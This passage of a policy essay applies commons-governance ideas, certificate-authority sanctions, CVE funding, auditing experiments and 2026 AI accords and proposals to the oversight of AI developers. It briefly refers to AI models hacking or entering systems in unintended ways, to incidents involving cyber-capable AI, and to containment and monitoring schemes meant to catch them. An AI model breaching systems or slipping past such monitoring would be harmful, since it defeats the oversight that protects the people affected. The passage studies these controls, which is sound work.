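Giving every organisation the right to stop a joint action can be expensive even if nobody misuses it. Suppose four organisations run an ordering platform together, and each is unreachable on 2% of days, independently of the others. If all four must approve the day's orders, the platform stops on 1 − 0.98⁴ = 7.8% of days, or about 28 days a year. If any three are enough, it stops on about 0.2% of days, or less than one day a year. If a lost day costs $10,000, requiring all four approvals costs about $275,000 a year more than requiring three. The organisations also have to allow for mistaken refusals and for members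 that block an action to win concessions on something else.

A less demanding rule would let any three organisations proceed unless the fourth objects. An absent organisation would then no longer stop the platform, but an objection that got lost or arrived late would have no effect. The buyer in the server purchase had this problem, because the supplier treated four hours of silence as permission to ship. An organisation can therefore rely on its right to stop the platform alone only if the others have agreed in advance to wait for its approval. That right also doesn't settle how to restart the platform, and Stellar's validators began to disagree when it was time to restart.

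The advantage of stopping depends on inaction being safe, but a developer that takes no action may continue training. If two developers will each pause only when certain that the other will, both will keep training for the same reason that the generals stay in camp. They could reverse the default by agreeing that training beyond a certain level requires fresh approval from both. A lost message would then cause a pause, but each developer could delay its rival by not replying.

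## What makes organisations keep shared rules that nobody can impose

After two developers agree to pause, either could still gain by quietly resuming work. Villages have long faced a similar problem with shared pastures, fisheries and canals, where each user gains by taking a little more and everyone shares the damage. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how some villages avoid this without a private owner or a government in charge, work that earned her a Nobel Prize in economics in 2009.

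### How users govern a commons

Around Valencia in Spain, farmers take turns to draw water from shared canals. A farmer whose turn is ending would like a few more minutes, but the next farmer is already waiting, so catching a cheat takes almost no effort. A court of farmers settles disputes every Thursday. Each canal has its own officials, who also meet to deal with the river they all depend on.

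Ostrom looked for specific rules that successful commons shared, but the rules varied too much from place to place, so she identified general conditions instead. *Addressing Negative Commons Governance with Positive Commons Principles* (Zhou and Ianchenko, 2026) lists eight: clear boundaries, rules that fit local conditions, a say for the people affected, monitoring, sanctions that match the seriousness of the offence, accessible ways to resolve disputes, recognition of users' right to organise, and several layers of governance for larger systems.

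Better monitoring allows smaller penalties. In the earlier example of two competing developers, relaxing a threshold earned a company $5 million more than staying strict. To make cheating unprofitable, the penalty has to exceed $20 million if others would notice a quarter of the time, but only $6.25 million if they would notice 80% of the time.

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor-Tomás reviewed more than 100 studies of commons, and about two-thirds supported Ostrom's conditions. Experiments help explain why. When people could pay to fine each other but couldn't talk, they managed a shared resource better but lost much of the benefit by fining too often. Groups that talked and chose their own system of fines earned 90% of the maximum possible. In a Colombian experiment, villagers who faced a compulsory limit on harvesting from a forest and a 1 in 16 chance of inspection took more than villagers who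 had no limit but could discuss the problem. A weakly enforced rule from outside can therefore restrain people less than an agreement they make themselves.

AI organisations meet only some of the conditions:

| Condition | Developers of advanced models | Deployers whose agents trade |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Partly: few companies train such models, but anyone can modify published weights | On a marketplace, but not on the open web |
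| A say in the rules | Yes for developers, little for outsiders they could harm | Usually limited, because the platform writes the rules |
| Monitoring | Weak: companies mostly report on themselves | Weak: each company's logs stop at its boundary |
| Graduated sanctions | None between developers | A marketplace can warn, suspend or ban |
| Cheap dispute resolution | None | A marketplace's dispute process, otherwise the courts |
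| Several layers of governance | Partly: national institutes and industry bodies, with no agreed division of work | Rare |

Antitrust law also limits AI developers' right to organise. But the most important gap is in monitoring, because developers can't penalise a breach they don't know about. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) interprets monitoring in AI as the ability to audit a model's data, behaviour and use of computing power. Rival developers rarely let each other carry out such audits.

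Villages can begin with a small fine because they can survive a first offence, but a warning comes too late once a developer has published the weights of a dangerous model. Graduated sanctions are therefore better suited to the smaller breaches that come before a disaster, such as a missed test or a late incident report.

Zhou and Ianchenko apply Ostrom's conditions to shared harms, which are closer to the problem with AI. One of their cases is the Linux kernel, the core of a free operating system, where the harm is faulty code. Contributors send changes to a maintainer responsible for one part of the kernel, who passes the good ones to Linux's creator, Linus Torvalds. In 2021, after researchers at the University of Minnesota deliberately submitted bugs, the project banned everyone with an email address from that university. Their other case is electronic waste. The Basel Convention, ratified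 by 191 countries, restricts trade in hazardous waste, but electronic waste still typically goes to countries where labour is cheap.

Zhou and Ianchenko conclude that clear boundaries and working layers of governance matter most. Two cases can't establish that, and Linux also has the advantage of a gatekeeper, meaning a party whose refusal to deal with an organisation shuts it out of something it needs. Torvalds can keep bad code out of the official release, although he can't make anyone write better code.

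### Any authority could vouch for any website

The web also relies on gatekeepers. When someone visits their bank's website, the browser must check that it has reached the bank and not an impostor. The site presents a certificate, a signed statement that links its address to a cryptographic key. A company called a certificate authority issues the certificate, and the browser accepts it if that authority is on the browser's list of trusted authorities. Chromium's *Frequently Asked Questions* calls this list a root store.

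According to *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper by the EU's cyber security agency, ENISA, browsers in 2011 trusted about 600 certificate authorities, and any of them could vouch for any website. A bank gained little by choosing a careful authority, because an attacker could break into a careless one and create a certificate in the bank's name. If each authority had an independent 0.1% chance of a serious breach in a year, the chance of at least one breach would be about 45%.

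DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority with about 50 employees. *Black Tulip*, the official investigation (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), found that an intruder entered its network on 17 June 2011 and created the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed the breach on 19 July and cancelled the false certificates it knew about. By the end of the month it believed the problem was over, but it had missed a certificate for Google's websites. Someone used that certificate for weeks to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran.

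DigiNotar didn't promptly tell its customers or the government. The false certificate became public on 28 August, after a user in Iran saw a warning in Google's Chrome browser, which had a built-in list of the authorities allowed to vouch for Google. MIT Technology Review's *Fake Certificates Reveal Flaws in the Internet's Security* quotes the security researcher Moxie Marlinspike, who thought such breaches were common but rarely noticed.

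Investigators identified 531 false certificates but couldn't rule out more, because the intruder had tampered with logs on the compromised servers. Browser makers couldn't block certificates they didn't know about, so they stopped trusting DigiNotar altogether. The Dutch government, which used DigiNotar's certificates for its own services, took over the company's operations, and DigiNotar was bankrupt by 20 September.

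DigiNotar had weak administrator passwords and no antivirus protection, even though an independent auditor had checked it every year. In March 2011, an attacker had also breached Comodo, a certificate authority with about a quarter of the market. Removing Comodo would have disrupted so many websites that ENISA wondered whether such companies were too large to fail.

### Public logs and the withdrawal of trust

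Engineers at Google proposed a public record of every certificate. An authority submits each new certificate to logs run by several organisations, and each log returns a signed timestamp. The log links its entries with hashes, so its operator can't secretly change or delete one. Since 2018, Chrome has rejected new certificates without these timestamps. A bank can search the logs for certificates issued in its name. Logs don't prevent an authority from issuing a false certificate, but Google could have used them to find DigiNotar's within about a day instead of seven weeks.

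In 2015 Google found through the logs that Symantec, whose certificates made up roughly 30% of those in use, had issued certificates for Google's addresses without permission. Symantec first reported 23 unauthorised test certificates, but later counts exceeded 2,600, and an outside researcher found more in 2017. Chrome stopped trusting Symantec's older certificates in April 2018 and the rest that October, by which time Symantec had sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert. Google could remove an authority of that size because websites had months to switch.

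Chrome stopped accepting new certificates from Entrust in November 2024, although nobody had broken into the company's systems. Entrust had repeatedly issued certificates that broke the rules, been slow to cancel them and failed to make the improvements it had promised. It sold its certificate business within months of losing Chrome's trust.

Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) announced the same sanction against Chunghwa Telecom in Taiwan and Netlock in Hungary. Chrome now shows a full-page warning if either company issued a site's certificate after 31 July 2025. According to the Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store*, older certificates keep working until they expire, and Chrome identifies them by their log timestamps. An authority therefore can't avoid the cut-off by backdating a certificate.

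These sanctions have removed bad authorities more reliably than they have reformed them. Unmitigated Risk's *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI*, a practitioner's comment, treats the 2025 case as another example of authorities repeating past failures.

### Are browsers a central authority?

A browser maker decides only which certificate authorities its own software trusts. It can't fine an authority or replace its managers. Google, Apple, Mozilla and Microsoft each keep a separate list of trusted authorities, and a company can override Chrome's decision on its own computers. Apple's policies prevent Google from applying its list to Chrome on iPhones.

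A certificate authority that Chrome rejects has little left to sell, because most people use Chrome. Browser makers can use this power to set rules as well as to punish offences. In 2019 certificate authorities voted down a proposal to cut the maximum life of a certificate to about 13 months. Apple imposed the limit anyway the following year by refusing certificates that lasted longer. DigiCert is now moving customers to newer root certificates because, from September 2027, Google will accept only two active ones from each authority.

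Browser makers are therefore a central authority over who can take part, but not over how members run the rest of their business. The checks on their power are weak. Google runs its own certificate authority, so it regulates its competitors, and a rejected certificate authority has no independent body to appeal to. Users are partly protected because Google publishes its rules, most recently in the *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026), and outsiders can check much of the evidence in the logs. Another browser maker can also reach a different decision.

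### A federation that depended on one hub

The CVE list gives each publicly known software flaw a unique number, so that a software maker, its customers and security companies can confirm that they are discussing the same flaw. More than 400 organisations around the world can assign these numbers, but a non-profit called MITRE runs the central system and the US government pays for it. The list had no substitute for either, whereas the web could lose one browser maker and still have others to enforce its rules.

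On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned that its contract would expire the next day. At the last minute, CISA extended it for 11 months. Without the extension, the members could still have found and fixed flaws, but they might have lost the common numbers that let them coordinate.

Some of the list's board members announced a foundation to take it over, and ENISA opened a European database the following month. A second list provides a backup, but someone then has to match its entries to those in the first. A shared AI incident registry would probably work better as one list with several funders than as several competing lists, as long as other organisations kept copies.

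### Who could play this part in AI

Browsers could enforce their rules on certificate authorities because violations were visible, websites could switch to another authority, and most people used one of a few browsers. No gatekeeper in AI has all three advantages.

Large buyers can refuse to use a product. The Observer article suggests contracts that require independent test results and evidence after an incident, and that let buyers suspend the product if agreed controls fail. PACT AI, a group launched in 2026 whose members include the National Retail Federation and Mount Sinai Health System, promotes independent verification. It has yet to show that its members will adopt common requirements. Buyers have little control over what happens before a sale, such as the test that led to the Hugging Face attack.

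Insurers can charge a careless company more or refuse to cover it. They helped spread multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, by making it a condition of cyber insurance. AIUC-1, a standard developed with input from companies including JPMorgan Chase and Microsoft, could do the same for AI agents. Independent auditors check whether a company meets the standard, and insurers already write policies based on it. The company behind AIUC-1 also sells insurance, so it has reasons both to certify customers and to avoid claims.

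Insurance works less well for the largest dangers because policies cap what they pay. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each year of causing $500 million of damage, and its owner's policy pays at most $10 million. The expected damage is $5 million a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $100,000. The premium therefore reflects only about 2% of the expected damage, which gives the owner too little incentive to prevent it. Some insurers have also begun to exclude AI from ordinary liability policies, which protects the insurers but doesn't make agents safer.

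Cloud providers are the closest equivalent to browsers, because there are only a few large providers and they can quickly cut off a developer's computing power. But a cloud provider would lose far more by refusing a leading developer than Google lost by removing Netlock. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have also invested in the developers they would have to police. Google and Meta run their own data centres, so no outside cloud provider could easily stop them.

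Model providers have similar power over deployers. A provider could withdraw its model from a company whose agents keep breaking a marketplace's rules, but the company could switch to another provider's model or run one with published weights on its own computers. A record of serious breaches shared among providers would make switching harder. It could also lead them to shut a company out of the market by mistake, so the company would need a quick way to appeal.

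AI also lacks an equivalent of the certificate logs. Signed receipts for agents' actions could fill part of this gap if suppliers refused orders without one. Receipts would not show how a developer tests its models in private, so somebody would still have to look inside the company to find out.

### Auditors and who pays them

An auditor can give gatekeepers the evidence they need to decide whom to exclude, but it can't exclude anyone itself. Its independence depends partly on who chooses and pays it. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested this in 2009 and 2010 with 473 factories in Gujarat, India, where factories normally hired the firms that measured their pollution. For about half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the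 pollution standard, and the factories polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. But it suggests that a common fund and random checks could make AI audits more reliable without an auditor that can give orders.

Evaluators who work inside a developer for long periods could also notice problems that a yearly visit would miss. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to such embedded evaluators in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. How much they achieve will depend on their access. OpenAI limited the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack to one week of events. Embedded evaluators would need the freedom to choose what they examine and to publish a warning without the company's consent.

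### The White House accord and the state laws

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord with President Trump. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments. Each company will:

- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and ensure that they don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways;
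- empower an internal team to check that these controls work;
- have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess them; and
- designate an independent board committee to receive the reports and ensure that the company fixes any problems.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new legal duty, although Trump called it "morally binding". It doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a single way of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies will meet regularly to develop standards. The four commitments set no deadline for a first audit and don't require anyone to publish the results, so a rival could find it hard to tell whether a signatory had complied.

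The accord could still matter if it leads to stronger rules. The signatories accept that turning the steps into law may make sense as the technology develops. A company that publicly promises an audit and never has one might also face a claim that it deceived its customers, though the claim would be difficult to prove. A federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation on 4 October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

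An earlier federal scheme is even harder for outsiders to check. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that a June order encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access before a model's release. Earlier drafts asked for 90 days. The framework for these reviews was confidential, and in September ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish it. Confidential reviews may find dangerous flaws, but they can't reassure a developer that its competitors are meeting the same standard.

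States can go further because they can make law. Illinois has adopted a requirement that developers be audited, and California has chosen to register auditors. An audit requirement can force a developer to let someone in, but it doesn't by itself stop the developer from choosing a lenient auditor or releasing a model after a bad report. The two approaches would work better together, because a register can help a state identify and exclude bad auditors but doesn't require any developer to hire one. Both are too new for anyone to know whether they change what developers do.

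### Proposals for an international body

On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries called for an international body to oversee AI models capable of cyber attacks, arguing that voluntary commitments are not enough. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that the body would set common containment standards and keep a registry of serious security incidents, which the scientists want to make public eventually. They also want developers to keep new frontier models disconnected from outside networks at first, under independent oversight.

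According to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*, the scientists' letter concedes that better ordinary security could have prevented some of the 2026 incidents. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who didn't sign it, thinks the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures. Even if he is right, there is still a case for outside checks, because the victims had no control over that engineering. His objection does suggest starting with containment standards that inspectors can test, rather than with predictions about future models.

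Governments have more direct objections. A state that admits international inspectors may reveal trade secrets or military capabilities, and it may not want foreigners to decide when its companies can release a product. Days before the letter appeared, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the EU's own AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. Until 11 October, the US government blocked American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models. If a government can cut off even a close ally's testers, an international body would need access that doesn't depend on the goodwill of the country it is inspecting.

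Earlier proposals went further. In September 2025, over 200 scientists and politicians called for binding international limits on the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI by the end of 2026 (Jackson, 2025, *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes halting dangerous advances in capability while leaving current, safe applications available. Such agreements need much stronger inspection than an incident registry does, because a country that secretly continued the banned work could gain a large advantage. Even a binding treaty may depend on its members' continued consent. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows a member to leave with three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

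A less intrusive option is for each country to supervise its own developers. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would give a national agency the power to investigate incidents and, where appropriate, coordinate emergency containment. An international body could then collect national reports and compare standards without entering any laboratory. This arrangement fits Ostrom's idea of governance in layers and leaves final decisions to each state, but it fails if a state protects a favoured company.

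An international registry could start without the power to give orders, as the certificate logs did. The logs became effective because Chrome rejected certificates that weren't in them. For an AI registry to have similar force, cloud providers, insurers or large buyers would have to refuse to deal with developers that didn't report to it.
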